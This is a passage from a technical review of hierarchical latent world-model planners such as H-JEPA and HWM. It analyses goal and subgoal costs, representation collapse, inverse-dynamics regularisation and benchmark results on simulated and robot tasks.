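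A cleaner way to measure the value of a cost is to freeze a flat model and change only the cost. *Time-to-Goal* (2026) does this with LeWM on the same four simulated tasks, using a learned temporal cost, and compares the result with H-JEPA planners of two to four levels. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) uses a similar design in a U-shaped maze, training a small adapter that changes the goal cost while the encoder and world model stay frozen. The adapter raised success from 41 to 48 out of 50 trials. The planner solved all 25 trials with a nearby goal under either cost, so the whole gain came from the 25 trials that needed a detour around the central wall, where successes rose from 16 to 23.

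That is good evidence that the cost can be the bottleneck even when the encoder and predictor are adequate. But the adapter had more direct information than H-JEPA's upper encoders, because it learned from 632 episodes collected in the maze for this purpose, while they learned only by predicting recordings.

### Cost maps and steady progress

In a maze, a good goal cost should grow with the length of the path to the goal. Zhang and colleagues chose a point in the ant's maze and mapped the latent distance from everywhere else to that point. At level 1, the distance is nearly the same everywhere except close by, so a planner that follows the gradient gets almost no guidance when it is far from the goal. At the higher levels, the cost rises gradually along the corridors. The maps come from a single training run.

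SIGReg may explain the flat region at level 1. It pushes the latent states towards a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 in every direction. Two independent vectors drawn from this distribution in 384 dimensions have an average squared distance of 768, with a standard deviation of only about 55. If the level-1 states come close to this distribution, most of them are about equally far from each other. The upper levels train towards the same distribution but end up further from it, which may partly explain why their distances stay graded.

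A cost can also be informative but wrong. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) drew similar maps for a two-room task with a plain level-1 distance. The planner solved 92 of 100 cases. In one failure, the agent got stuck beside the doorway, where the cost was among the lowest 3% on the map but the shortest path to the goal was still 83 pixels long. The same planner solved all 100 cases when the cost measured distance along the set of realistic latent states instead of in a straight line.

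Plain latent distance misorders positions more often when they are in the room opposite the goal. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* tested whether the cost ranked pairs of positions by the length of the legal route to the goal in 16 unseen cases with a dividing wall. Plain distance ranked 71.9% of all pairs correctly, but only 48.5% of pairs in the room opposite the goal, which is about chance. The adapter raised these figures to 85.8% and 77.1%.

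For H-JEPA, the score for how steadily the goal cost falls along an expert's path offers another check. It is the negative rank correlation between cost and time. If the costs of four successive frames are 10, 7, 8 and 2, the small rise in the middle reduces the score from 1 to 0.8. Zhang and colleagues calculated it for the level-1 distance and for two kinds of level-2 distance:

| Task | Level 1 | Level 2, shared space (HWM) | Level 2, own space (H-JEPA) |
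|---|---|---|---|
| Visual AntMaze | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Push-T | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| OGBench Cube | 0.65 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| FourRoom | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.85 |

HWM's level 2 uses the same latent states as its level 1, so its small improvements can't come from abstraction. They probably come from scoring fewer frames at level 2. H-JEPA improves the results much further on three tasks, but not on Push-T.

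Despite the perfect score on Cube, the level-2 projection cut the two-level model's success in the flat-planning test from 24.0% to 13.3%. A cost that falls steadily along an expert's path is not enough for good planning. The planner also has to score thousands of candidates that no expert would have produced, and the measure includes none of these. A cost that tracked how much of the usual routine the arm had completed would score 1, even if it ignored whether the gripper was holding the cube.

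The score also doesn't depend on how much the cost drops at each step. Costs of 10, 9.9, 9.8 and 0 would give a perfect score of 1, even though the first three would give a planner almost no guidance. Rank correlation therefore can't detect the flat region seen in the cost maps.

A well-shaped cost is still unreliable if the predictions it scores are wrong. On Push-T, *WARP-JEPA* compared H-JEPA's gradient search with a network that proposes whole action sequences and was trained partly to imitate recorded actions. The gradient search found plans with a much lower predicted goal cost (16.9 against 73.7) but succeeded less often (42% of trials against 48%). Its actions were also further from the recorded ones. A likely reason is that a thorough search finds action sequences for which the world model's errors make the predicted cost too low. A more abstract goal cost doesn't prevent this, because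 the search can still exploit errors in the features that remain.

### When the slow feature is the background

The training pressure to encode only what is predictable removes the ant's legs from the upper levels' representations, and it can also remove a robot from level 1's. On DROID, the encoder kept information about the room but lost the robot's arm, which is predictable only when the actions are known. Zhang and colleagues call this slow-feature collapse.

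The problem is older than hierarchical planners. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) trained JEPAs on images of a moving dot in front of a noisy background and tested whether a probe could find the dot. JEPAs matched or beat models that reconstruct pixels when the noise changed at every step, but failed when the noise stayed fixed. *MotionJEPA* (2026) cites later work that reproduced the failure with other architectures and with noise that changes at different speeds.

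An encoder can satisfy the loss and still be useless for planning. Suppose an encoder assigns each room a random vector from a Gaussian and outputs that vector for every image from the room. The predictor can achieve zero error by copying its input. SIGReg doesn't penalise this encoder either, because the vectors follow a Gaussian across many rooms. But the current image and the goal image come from the same room, so the distance between their vectors is zero before the robot has moved, and every plan gets a goal cost of zero.

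Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a regulariser depends only on the overall distribution of individual latent states, it can't rule out the collapsed solution, provided that the rooms are varied enough. Training may not find that solution, because other encoders can also have zero loss, such as one that keeps an arm's position when the next position follows exactly from the current one and the action. So the researchers also trained models on DROID with five different weights on SIGReg and no other protection against collapse, and all of them collapsed. A larger weight only delayed when planning broke down, from epoch 7 to epoch 48.

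For DROID, the researchers scored each plan by how closely it followed the path of the human operator's gripper. A score of 100% means the same path, 0% means no better than keeping still, and a negative score means worse than keeping still. With the largest SIGReg weight, the average score peaked at 8% during training and later fell to −81% in a run that continued to the end of training. By then, at most 1.6% of the variance in the latent states was within recordings, and the rest was between them.

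Even partial collapse can hurt planning. The researchers attribute 75% of the latent variance on DROID to differences between recordings, compared with 28% on Cube, where the scene barely changes. These differences cancel out when the planner compares a predicted state with a goal from the same recording, so only the remaining 25% of the variance can distinguish one arm position from another.

### Recovering the arm from the actions

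The remedy is the inverse-dynamics term, here with $I$ for the small network that has to recover the action:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{idm}} = \frac{1}{d_a}\,\big\|I(z_t, z_{t+1}) - a_t\big\|_2^2$$

Here $d_a$ is the number of components in an action, and training averages the error over time. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) gives the intuition that if the action can be recovered from two latent states, those states must contain the features that the action controls. If they contain only the room, the network's best guess is the average action for that room. When actions are scaled to a variance of 1 and the room reveals nothing about them, the error is then at least 1. H-JEPA multiplies the term by 100 at level 1 on DROID, so the collapsed encoder, which had zero loss without this term, has a loss of at least 100 with it.

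At level 2, the network has to recover the macro-action instead. The training procedure blocks the gradient from this term to the macro-action, because otherwise the action encoder could make the task easier by producing macro-actions that are all alike.

Zhang and colleagues varied the inverse-dynamics and SIGReg terms in a grid of 16 training runs on DROID, and planning worked only when they used both. Without SIGReg, the latent states used the equivalent of at most 14 of 384 directions, however strong the inverse-dynamics term was, and the plans were worse than keeping still. With SIGReg but no inverse dynamics, the latent states filled the space but the plans stayed close to zero. *Sensorimotor World Models*, however, uses inverse dynamics as its only regulariser, so the need for SIGReg may depend on the data or the architecture.

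The first failure is the familiar one, in which the vectors hardly vary. The second is harder to notice because the usual statistics look normal. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) also treats the selective loss of information about the effects of actions as a separate problem.

The inverse-dynamics term needs recorded actions, so it can't be used on ordinary video. One substitute that doesn't need them rewards latent states for changing over time. This kept the predictor from simply copying its input, but it doesn't distinguish the arm from a moving shadow. The best run ended with a score of 2%, compared with 31% for a model with inverse dynamics.

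The inverse-dynamics term also doesn't protect information about objects that the actions aren't moving, which a goal cost may need. In the 2022 experiments with several dots, as Zhang and colleagues recount them, an inverse-dynamics model located the dot that the actions controlled with an error of 0.035. For a dot that stood still, the error was 0.272, no better than chance. A cup on a table stands still until the gripper reaches it, and its position may be what the goal image is meant to show. The prediction loss may preserve the cup's position, since a stationary object is easy to predict, but neither term guarantees that this position has much weight in the distance.

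*Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (2026) also notes that two latent states may not determine what happened between them, because different action sequences can connect the same two states. This should be a bigger problem at upper levels, where one macro-action stands for several commands and there are more ways to get from one state to the next. The paper's model predicts the net change in the robot's joint angles, which the two end states do determine. This requires recordings that include joint angles.

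With the inverse-dynamics term, a two-level H-JEPA followed the human operators' paths on DROID clearly better than a two-level HWM with the same planner settings. However, probing had shown little selective abstraction on DROID. A separate space can apparently help for a reason other than losing fast detail, perhaps because it weights the same features differently.

The evidence from DROID is also weaker than the evidence from the simulated tasks. The researchers scored plans for 16 recorded clips but didn't run the plans on a robot. When they applied the same path score to Cube, where they could observe the outcome, every trial with a very low score failed, but so did most trials with a higher score.

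## Subgoals as costs for the level below

Below the top level, each planner minimises a subgoal cost, which is the distance between the state it predicts and the subgoal it receives from the level above. Researchers have tested two versions of this cost. HWM compares the lower level's prediction with the subgoal directly, while H-JEPA first passes the prediction through the upper encoder.

### Matching the state directly

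HWM's levels share one latent space, so the lower planner can measure its last prediction directly against the subgoal, which is the state that the upper planner predicts after its first macro-action:

$$\tilde z_1 = F^{(2)}(l_1^*;\, z_0), \qquad C_{\text{sub}} = \big\|F^{(1)}(a_0, \ldots, a_{h-1};\, z_0) - \tilde z_1\big\|_1$$

Here $F^{(1)}$ and $F^{(2)}$ are the two predictors, $z_0$ is the current latent state, $l_1^*$ is the first macro-action of the selected plan, $h$ is the lower horizon, and the distance is a sum of absolute differences. The lower level's cost doesn't include the final goal, so a gripper can move away from its position in the goal image, for example to fetch a cup, without penalty at level 1.

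On Push-T with the goal 75 environment steps ahead, the upper planner starts with five macro-actions. The lower planner makes five predictions, each covering five environment steps, and the agent executes all 25 steps before it takes a new image and plans again. The agent has time for five rounds, and the upper plan gets one macro-action shorter each round.

On the robot and on Push-T, HWM learned its macro-actions from chunks of varying length, so a subgoal has no fixed arrival time. The lower planner plans to reach the subgoal at the end of its own horizon. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (2026) instead limits the number of environment steps between consecutive subgoals. In H-JEPA, the stride fixes the arrival time.

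The success of the upper search depends heavily on how the macro-actions represent the lower-level actions. HWM solved 83% of the hardest maze tasks with learned macro-actions, but 37% when its upper level searched over the raw actions placed end to end. In a separate test on these mazes, success also varied with the length of an upper step, from 50% at 6 time steps to 78% at 12 and 75% at 14.

### Matching through the upper encoder

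In H-JEPA, the components of a level-2 state and a level-1 state mean different things, so subtracting one from the other makes no sense. The lower planner has to translate its own predictions first. With stride $s$, it encodes every $s$-th predicted state with the level-2 encoder and compares the results with the states of the upper plan:

$$\tilde z^{(2)}_i = E^{(2)}\big(\hat z^{(1)}_{is}\big), \qquad i = 1, \ldots, K$$

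$$C_{\text{sub}} = \big\|\tilde z^{(2)}_K - \hat z^{(2),*}_K\big\|_2^2 + \beta \sum_{i=1}^{K-1} \big\|\tilde z^{(2)}_i - \hat z^{(2),*}_i\big\|_2^2$$

The lower planner tries to match $K$ subgoals over a horizon of $K \times s$ steps. The weight $\beta$ sets how much the earlier subgoals count relative to the last one. If $\beta$ is zero, the lower planner may take any route to the last subgoal.

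Suppose a robot has to fetch a cup and put it on a shelf, and the upper plan has three predicted states: gripper at the cup, cup in the air, and cup on the shelf. One lower-level plan goes straight to the shelf without the cup and misses the three subgoals by squared distances of 4, 1 and 0.1. The last distance is small because the cup takes up little of the image. Another plan fetches the cup and misses the subgoals by 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. With $\beta = 0$, the plans' costs are 0.1 and 0.3, so the planner leaves the cup behind. With $\beta = 0.5$, the costs are 2.6 and 0.5, so it fetches the cup.

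On the simulated tasks, where the agent replans as it goes, Zhang and colleagues set $K$ to 1, so the sum disappears and $\beta$ has no effect. With three levels on AntMaze, one round of planning starts like this:

1. Level 3 plans its five macro-actions. Its first predicted state, for step 20, becomes the subgoal for level 2.
2. Level 2 plans two macro-actions, predicts the states at steps 10 and 20, and compares the encoding of the second one with its subgoal. Its own prediction for step 10 becomes the subgoal for level 1.
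3. Level 1 plans real actions for ten environment steps, and the ant executes them. Then all three levels plan again from a new image.

Subgoals make the search much smaller. The ant has eight joint torques, and one level-1 step contains five environment steps, so each level-1 action has 40 numbers. The flat planner starts with a horizon of 23 such steps, so it must choose 920 numbers at once. In the hierarchy, level 3 chooses 20 numbers, level 2 chooses 8 and level 1 chooses 80.

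The implementation differs slightly from the formula at level 1, where the planner scores its last two predicted states. When level 1 follows a subgoal, its horizon is only two steps, so it compares both states with a subgoal meant for the second. This presumably favours plans that reach the subgoal early.

### Which lower states satisfy a subgoal

Zhang and colleagues don't define the set of lower states that satisfy a subgoal, but it follows from their cost. With $K = 1$, the cost is zero for every state in the set

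$$S\big(\hat z^{(2),*}\big) = \big\{\, z^{(1)} : E^{(2)}\big(z^{(1)}\big) = \hat z^{(2),*} \,\big\}$$

If the upper encoder returns its input unchanged, as in a shared latent space, this set contains a single state. If the encoder discards information, the set contains all the lower states that differ from one another only in that information.

Suppose a level-1 state of the ant consists of its position along a corridor and its leg pose, which swings between −1 and 1 as it walks. The upper level predicts that the ant will be at position 3. In a shared space, the subgoal must also include a leg pose. The upper predictor can't know where in its stride the ant will be, and a predictor trained on squared error then outputs the average, which is 0. The subgoal is (3, 0). An upper encoder that keeps only the position gives a subgoal of 3. Three lower-level plans have these squared distances:

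| Plan ends at (position, pose) | Cost in the shared space | Cost in the upper space |
|---|---|---|
| (3.0, 0.9) | 0.81 | 0 |
| (3.0, −0.7) | 0.49 | 0 |
| (2.5, 0.1) | 0.26 | 0.25 |

In the shared space, the planner selects the plan that stops short, because that plan happens to leave the legs near the average pose. In the upper space, the two plans that reach the right place have equally low cost, so the planner selects either one.

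If the upper encoder only shrinks the pose to a tenth of its size, exactly one lower state matches the subgoal, but the ranking of the three plans in the upper space hardly changes. A planner that accepts any cost below 0.04 would then tolerate position errors of up to 0.2 and pose errors of up to 2, which is more than the legs can swing. In practice, the set of acceptable lower states is a region stretched along the directions that the upper encoder scales down.

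With more than two levels, each level receives only the subgoal from directly above. If level 1 matches its subgoal exactly, its state also has the level-3 encoding that level 2 planned for that moment, because the level-3 encoder receives the same input. An inexact match doesn't guarantee even a similar level-3 encoding, because the encoder can enlarge a small difference.

LeCun's version of a subgoal is a condition, such as the ingredients being mixed. It has more in common with H-JEPA's subgoal than with HWM's, since many lower states can satisfy it:

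| Version | What the upper level passes down | Lower states with zero cost |
|---|---|---|
| HWM | A predicted state in the shared space | One |
| H-JEPA | A predicted state in the upper space | All states with that upper encoding |
| LeCun's condition | A macro-action | All states that meet the condition |

However, an H-JEPA subgoal fixes every feature that the upper encoder keeps, even those that don't matter for the task. For example, an upper encoder would probably keep the position of a bowl on a counter, because the bowl moves rarely and predictably. The subgoal would then require mixed batter in a bowl at one particular place, although the cook only needs mixed batter. The upper encoder learns during training which differences to ignore, and it ignores the same ones for every task, whereas a condition can change with the task.

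A distance also can't express a requirement like "at least position 3". If the ant has to get past a door at position 3, being at 4 is as good as being at 3, but a subgoal of 3 gives position 4 the same cost as position 2.

On Push-T and Cube, H-JEPA also passes the first macro-action of the level-2 plan down to level 1. Level 1 pools its own planned actions into a macro-action and adds a penalty, with weight 0.2, if the two differ. This penalty is still not a condition in LeCun's sense, because it compares actions and ignores the state they lead to. Because of the penalty, the results on these two tasks don't test the state subgoal alone.

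### HWM on a robot arm, a pushing task and mazes

The robot experiments in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (HWM) provide the most direct evidence that predicted subgoals can work. A Franka arm had to pick up a cup or a box and put it down as shown in a single goal image. Each object was tested on ten pairs of start and goal, with five trials per pair. Another 35 trials covered seven tasks of opening or closing a drawer. The flat planner used the same network design and training data as HWM's lower level.

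| Task | Flat planner | HWM | 95% interval for HWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0 of 50 | 35 of 50 (70%) | 55–82% |
| Box | 0 of 50 | 30 of 50 (60%) | 45–74% |
| Drawer | 10 of 35 (29%) | 25 of 35 (71%) | 54–85% |

The intervals are probably too narrow because they treat all trials as independent. With the cup, HWM succeeded in all five trials for six of the ten pairs and failed in all five for two, so repeating a trial gave little new information. Counting each pair once, by the majority of its trials, gives HWM seven successes out of ten and widens the interval to 35–93%. The flat planner never succeeded on any of these pairs, so only the size of HWM's advantage is in doubt.

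The same two pairs failed in every trial with both objects, and a third succeeded in only one of five trials with each. The paper attributes failures mainly to perception errors, such as misjudged depth, and to near misses. It also suggests that coarse subgoals may lose details that the lower level needs.

On Push-T, HWM's advantage over flat DINO-WM grows with the distance to the goal. HWM solved 89% of tasks at 25 steps, 78% at 50 and 61% at 75. The flat planner's success rate fell to 17% at 75 steps.

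The maze experiments trained PLDM on 25 layouts and tested it on 20 new ones. Flat PLDM and HWM both solved all the tasks with start and goal 5 to 8 grid cells apart. At 9 to 12 cells, HWM solved 95% and flat PLDM 84%, and at 13 to 16 cells, HWM solved 83% and flat PLDM 44%. But the same paper's comparison of model sizes gives 63% for a flat PLDM of the usual size on the hardest tasks, which would reduce HWM's gain there from 39 points to 20. The planning horizons on these tasks also differed, since HWM's upper plan began with 47 macro-actions of ten steps each, while the flat planner planned 250 steps ahead.

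The researchers tested whether HWM's upper level predicts distant states better by comparing both predictors' outputs on held-out DROID recordings with the real future latent states. To predict two seconds ahead, the lower predictor must run up to 16 times on its own output, while the upper predictor runs once. The lower predictor was more accurate up to about 1 second ahead, and the upper one beyond about 1.5 seconds. This supports taking distant targets from the upper level and leaving short movements to the lower one. However, the test used recorded actions, and a planner's search may choose macro-actions for which the upper predictor is much less accurate.

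Adding an upper level doesn't always help. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), the flat LeWM planner's success on Push-T fell from 94.0% at 25 steps to 52.7% at 50 and 18.0% at 75, almost the same decline as DINO-WM's. A straightforward hierarchical version, with an HWM-style upper planner on top of LeWM, didn't fix this decline. At 25 steps, its best setting used an upper plan of just one macro-action, so it was barely hierarchical.

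### What better subgoals would achieve

A planner with subgoals can fail because the subgoals are bad or because the lower level can't reach good ones. Replacing the predicted subgoals with ones known to be good helps tell these two causes apart.

For the robot, the researchers prepared an image of the gripper at the object for each of the ten pairs. With these images as subgoals, the flat planner and HWM each succeeded in 80% of trials with the cup and 80% with the box. The flat planner's world model was therefore good enough for most of these tasks, but it lacked an intermediate target. When HWM used its own predicted subgoals instead, its success rate was 10 percentage points lower with the cup and 20 lower with the box. Better subgoals of this kind probably wouldn't help with the 20% of trials that failed even with the prepared images.

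*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested subgoals taken from an expert's recording of the same episode. A planner that predicted five steps ahead succeeded in 30% of episodes when its target was the final goal image, and in 76% when its target was the expert's frame five steps ahead. With the subgoals, it still solved every episode it had solved without them. A planner that predicted thirty steps ahead towards the final goal reached 47% with the same computing budget. In an earlier comparison, an untrained predictor with the same kind of subgoals succeeded in only 0.8% of episodes, so the subgoals are not enough on their own. The paper describes obtaining such subgoals without an expert as an open problem.

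How much good subgoals help also depends on the task. *GEMS* (2026), which introduces a subgoal generator, gave a LeWM planner the frame that an expert reached 15 steps later. The planner then solved 94.0% of tasks on Cube and 79.3% on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, but only 35.6% on a version of Cube with two cubes. Most failures on the two-cube task remain even with an expert's subgoals, so the lower planner or its subgoal cost must be causing them, although a frame 15 steps ahead may also be too far away for a task with so many separate movements. The generated subgoals closed 97.7% of the gap between the flat planner and the expert subgoals on Cube, 68.2% on Meta-World and 49.8% on the two-cube task.

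### Shared and separate spaces at equal depth

The original HWM results can't show whether a separate space for each level is better than a shared one, because they come from different world models and tasks than H-JEPA's. Zhang and colleagues therefore rebuilt HWM in their own code. They gave it the same data, training settings and number of levels as H-JEPA, but replaced every encoder above level 1 with one that returns its input unchanged. With this change, H-JEPA's subgoal cost is the same as HWM's, except that H-JEPA's squares the differences.

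The rebuilt HWM did better than flat LeWM on all four simulated tasks, so a hierarchy can help even without more abstract states. On AntMaze, separate spaces improved results much further, nearly doubling success with three levels. On Cube, they gave a smaller advantage with three and four levels. On FourRoom and Push-T, they made little difference.

The FourRoom result is surprising. The upper levels of H-JEPA lose information about the distractor's position there, and abstract goal costs improved flat planning, so abstract subgoals might be expected to help as well. Perhaps the subgoals were already so close that the distractor's position had little effect on the ranking of plans.

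The large difference on AntMaze isn't due to the subgoal cost alone, because separate latent spaces also change the goal cost at the top and what the level-1 encoder learns. In the rebuilt HWM, all levels train together on one latent space, which has to be detailed enough for 5 environment steps and predictable over 20. The original HWM avoids this conflict because its encoder is already frozen when the upper level trains. A cleaner test would keep a trained H-JEPA fixed, translate its level-2 subgoals back into full level-1 states, and compare how the lower planner does with each version.

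Planners with a shared space can also do better by choosing subgoals differently. Xiang and Liu (2026), in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models*, kept HWM's upper predictor and lower planner but replaced the search over macro-actions with a small network. The network takes the current state and the goal and outputs a vector, which the upper predictor turns into a subgoal. The network raised success by 19 to 36 points over HWM's own search on three of four simulated benchmarks and made no difference on the fourth. It also beat the search of a two-level H-JEPA on all four. Evidently, HWM's upper predictor could produce better subgoals than HWM's search had found. The comparison doesn't include a three-level H-JEPA, which does much better than a two-level one on AntMaze.

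### Adding more levels

Success doesn't rise steadily with the number of levels. These are the results for the full H-JEPA planner, in percent, with standard errors over three seeds:

| Task | Flat LeWM | 2 levels | 3 levels | 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 18.0 ± 3.5 | 39.3 ± 3.7 | 73.3 ± 3.5 | 63.3 ± 7.7 |
| FourRoom | 40.7 ± 6.8 | 81.3 ± 6.7 | 96.0 ± 1.1 | 80.0 ± 4.0 |
| Cube | 32.0 ± 6.1 | 47.3 ± 2.7 | 60.0 ± 5.0 | 55.3 ± 4.4 |
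| Push-T | 40.0 ± 2.3 | 45.3 ± 1.3 | 17.3 ± 3.5 | 0.7 ± 0.7 |

On AntMaze, adding a third level raises performance by 34 points, far more than the uncertainty. Adding a fourth lowers it by 10 points, only slightly more than that change's standard error of about 8.

The three-level planner skips level 3 on Cube, so its improvement over the two-level planner can't come from an extra layer of subgoals. In both planners, level 2 plans towards the goal and level 1 follows level 2's subgoal. Training with a third level may have improved the lower two. Level 2 also tries more candidate plans in the three-level planner (800) than in the two-level one (100).

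On Push-T, the three-level model does much worse than the two-level model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the short recordings, as they do for the four-level model. The three-level model needs clips of at least 61 environment steps, compared with 16 for LeWM. An average episode of 125 steps has 110 possible starting points for a 16-step clip but only 65 for a 61-step clip. Over the whole dataset, the three-level model gets 58% as many clips per epoch as LeWM. The rebuilt HWM also gets worse at three levels, which fits this explanation, since a separate latent space can't be the cause there.

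The number of clips can't be the whole explanation, though. The four-level model on Cube had only 42% as many clips as LeWM and fewer in total than the three-level model on Push-T, yet it succeeded in 55.3% of trials. One difference is that the planner on Cube skips levels 3 and 4, so it doesn't matter if they are badly trained, whereas on Push-T level 3 chooses the first subgoal.

Flat tests of the same Push-T models support this. With the native cost and no subgoals, level 1 of the three-level model succeeded in 30.7% of trials, so following subgoals from above made it worse. In the four-level model, level 1 succeeded in only 1.3% of trials on its own, so the problem extends to the lowest level and better subgoals would hardly help.

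### Steady progress towards a subgoal

If a subgoal is close enough, the lower level's cost should fall steadily on the way there, even where the distance to the final goal rises. Zhang and colleagues tested this on expert recordings with the same score they used for goal costs, where 1 means the cost falls at every step. They cut each recording into segments that end at a subgoal. Within each segment, they started the level-1 predictor from the real state and computed the score by comparing its predictions with the subgoal.

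| Task | Level-1 goal cost | Subgoal cost, HWM | Subgoal cost, H-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Push-T | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Cube | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| FourRoom | 0.56 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The subgoal cost falls more steadily than the goal cost on every task, but the comparison favours short segments. With a stride of 3, a segment has four points if the starting state counts. The cost is lowest at the last point, which is the subgoal, so the average score is 0.6 even if the other three costs come in random order. Under the same assumption, the average for a recording with 25 points is only 0.12. Some of the improvement over the goal cost would therefore appear even if the subgoal cost gave no guidance before the last step.

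The comparison between HWM and H-JEPA is fairer because their segments are equally long. Their scores are the same on AntMaze, where H-JEPA plans much better, and H-JEPA's score is higher on FourRoom, where they plan about equally well. A steadier subgoal cost therefore doesn't explain H-JEPA's advantage on AntMaze. H-JEPA's more abstract top-level goal cost may matter more.

The subgoals in this test were also encodings of real future frames from the recording. During planning, the lower level instead receives predicted states, which may be wrong or unreachable, so the scores measure the subgoal cost under favourable conditions.

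### Plans for real robot recordings

H-JEPA's only test on real-world data used 16 recorded DROID clips, and no robot carried out the plans. Zhang and colleagues chose pick-and-place clips of about seven seconds with good lighting, a clear view and fairly large objects, and gave the planners the first and last frame of each. The two-level planner followed the human operator's path more closely than flat LeWM with the same inverse-dynamics term, and it needed less computation. It also beat a two-level HWM.

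Because the planner couldn't take new images along the way, it had to plan the whole clip at once. Level 2 predicted 12 states, and level 1 tried to match all of them over 36 steps, with $\beta = 0.5$. The first 11 subgoals had a total weight of 5.5, compared with 1 for the last, so the subgoal cost mostly rewarded following the route. The path score also rewarded this, so this weighting may have helped both hierarchical planners against the flat one. The weighting can't explain H-JEPA's advantage over HWM, since both used the same $\beta$.

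The score uses only the gripper's position, so a plan that follows the operator's path perfectly but never closes the gripper would get 100%. On Cube, where the simulator shows whether the arm has grasped the cube, some flat and hierarchical planners had equal path scores but very different success at grasping. On a simulated drawer-closing task, higher path scores correlated only moderately with a more fully closed drawer. The researchers therefore treat a higher score on DROID as evidence that one planner is better than another, but not as a measure of how much more successful it is.

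## When a subgoal is unreachable or misleading

The upper planner picks a subgoal because its model predicts that the goal lies a few steps beyond it. The upper cost measures only how close the last predicted state comes to the goal, not whether the lower level can reach the subgoal, so a plan can have a very low cost and still be impossible to carry out.

### A route through the wall

In the floor example from the first section, the agent stands at (0, 0), the goal is at (0, 2), and a wall at height 1 has its only door at (3, 1). A lower-level action moves the agent by at most one unit, and an upper step covers two such actions. Here the recordings come from an expert who never walks into walls, so the many macro-actions that mean "two units up" all start on open floor. The upper predictor has learned to add the movement to the position, and it does the same in front of the wall.

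The upper planner compares two plans of four macro-actions each. The route through the door needs all four, and small prediction errors leave its end about 0.4 units from the goal. The straight route needs only one macro-action and stays in place for the other three, so its error is only about 0.1 units.

| Upper plan | Upper cost | First subgoal | Lowest subgoal cost at level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
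| Straight up, then stay | 0.01 | (0, 2) | 1.21 |
| Through the door | 0.16 | (2, 0) | 0 |

The upper planner selects the straight route. The level-1 predictor handles the wall correctly, so the best level-1 plan stops at (0, 0.9), 1.1 units short of the subgoal. The agent walks up to the wall and takes a new image, but the upper planner selects the straight route again because replanning updates the agent's position without correcting the upper predictor.

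*WARP-JEPA* shows an episode of FourRoom in which H-JEPA's planner gets trapped against the first interior wall. It is unclear from the episode whether the upper model predicted a way through the wall or the search failed to find the door. Zhang and colleagues close each door in this environment with a probability of one half at the start of an episode, so a route that worked in one recording may be blocked in the next.

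The search makes this problem worse because it favours plans whose cost the predictor underestimates. On Push-T, *WARP-JEPA* passed an expert's actions through H-JEPA's level-2 predictor. The median predicted cost was 215, even though the expert had reached the end of each recorded segment. Gradient search found plans with a predicted cost of 16.9, and the best of 32 random plans had 275. Two unrelated states would be about 384 apart if the latent states had the Gaussian distribution that SIGReg aims for, so the predictor placed the expert more than halfway to a random state. The plans from gradient search, whose predicted cost was about 13 times lower than the expert's, were mostly plans that benefited from the predictor's errors.

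A predicted state can also be one that no observation produces. In H-JEPA, no level-1 state then satisfies the subgoal, and the lower planner can only get as close as possible. Xiang and Liu tried subgoals spaced evenly along the straight line between the current latent state and the goal. With these subgoals, the same lower planner solved 4.7% of tasks on Cube, 1.3% on Push-T and none on FourRoom or AntMaze. Under SIGReg's 192-dimensional Gaussian, a latent state has a squared length of about 192, give or take 20, but the midpoint between two unrelated states has a squared length of only about 96, so it would not resemble any real state. Some of the subgoals may also have been realistic states on the far side of a wall, and the experiment doesn't distinguish these cases.

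### What bounds on macro-actions catch and miss

Both HWM and H-JEPA keep the upper search near the macro-actions that occurred in training. HWM stores the latest 4,096 of them. Its planner draws the first candidates from a Gaussian that matches their mean and standard deviation in each component, and after every round of sampling it clips each component to their 2nd-to-98th percentile range. H-JEPA does the same with the last 4,000 macro-actions, but clips after every gradient step. On DROID, H-JEPA instead clips macro-actions to within two standard deviations of the mean, and also clips the real actions at level 1.

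This rules out extreme inputs, for which a neural network's predictions can be arbitrary. But the bounds apply to each component separately, so they allow combinations that never occurred in the data. Suppose one component encodes speed and another how sharply the ant turns, and the recorded ant either ran fast in a straight line or turned sharply at low speed. A fast, sharp turn is within both ranges, although the predictor was never trained on one.

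The bounds also exclude some real behaviour. If the four components were independent, about 85% (0.96⁴) of the training macro-actions would fall within all four ranges. The other 15% may include a rare manoeuvre that a task needs.

Neither planner's bounds depend on the current state. In the wall example, "two units up" is one of the most ordinary macro-actions and is wrong only in front of the wall, so the bounds don't exclude it there. A sequence of ordinary macro-actions can also lead to a predicted state far from the training data, because nothing bounds the predictor's output.

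The number of components in a macro-action also matters. In an appendix, *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* divides upper plans into invalid plans, valid plans with subgoals the lower planner can't reach, and valid plans with reachable subgoals. On the robot arm, four components worked best. With very few, the plans were mostly invalid. From four up, they were usually valid, but with many components the lower planner had more trouble following them, and its actions became less similar to an expert's.

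Whether a subgoal is reachable depends on the lower planner's horizon and cost as well as on what is physically possible. The lower planner on the robot looks only two steps ahead. Most of the training video ran at 3 to 10 frames per second, so two steps last at most about 0.7 seconds, whereas an upper step in training could last almost four seconds. The arm can often reach a subgoal that is three seconds away, but this planner only gets there if every short move brings the arm closer. It can't reach a subgoal on the other side of an obstacle, even if the arm could go around.

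### Finding the faulty part

A hierarchical planner can fail because the encoder dropped something important, a predictor was wrong, or a search returned a poor plan. The robot test with hand-made subgoals helps tell these causes apart. Adding one subgoal image raised the flat planner's success from 0% to 80% with the same encoder and predictor. The image couldn't have helped if the latent states had lacked the information needed for grasping, so the flat planner's complete failure was a planning error.

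Good subgoals don't make up for a weak controller, though. Octo, a robot policy trained on demonstrations, got the same intermediate images and succeeded in only 20% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box.

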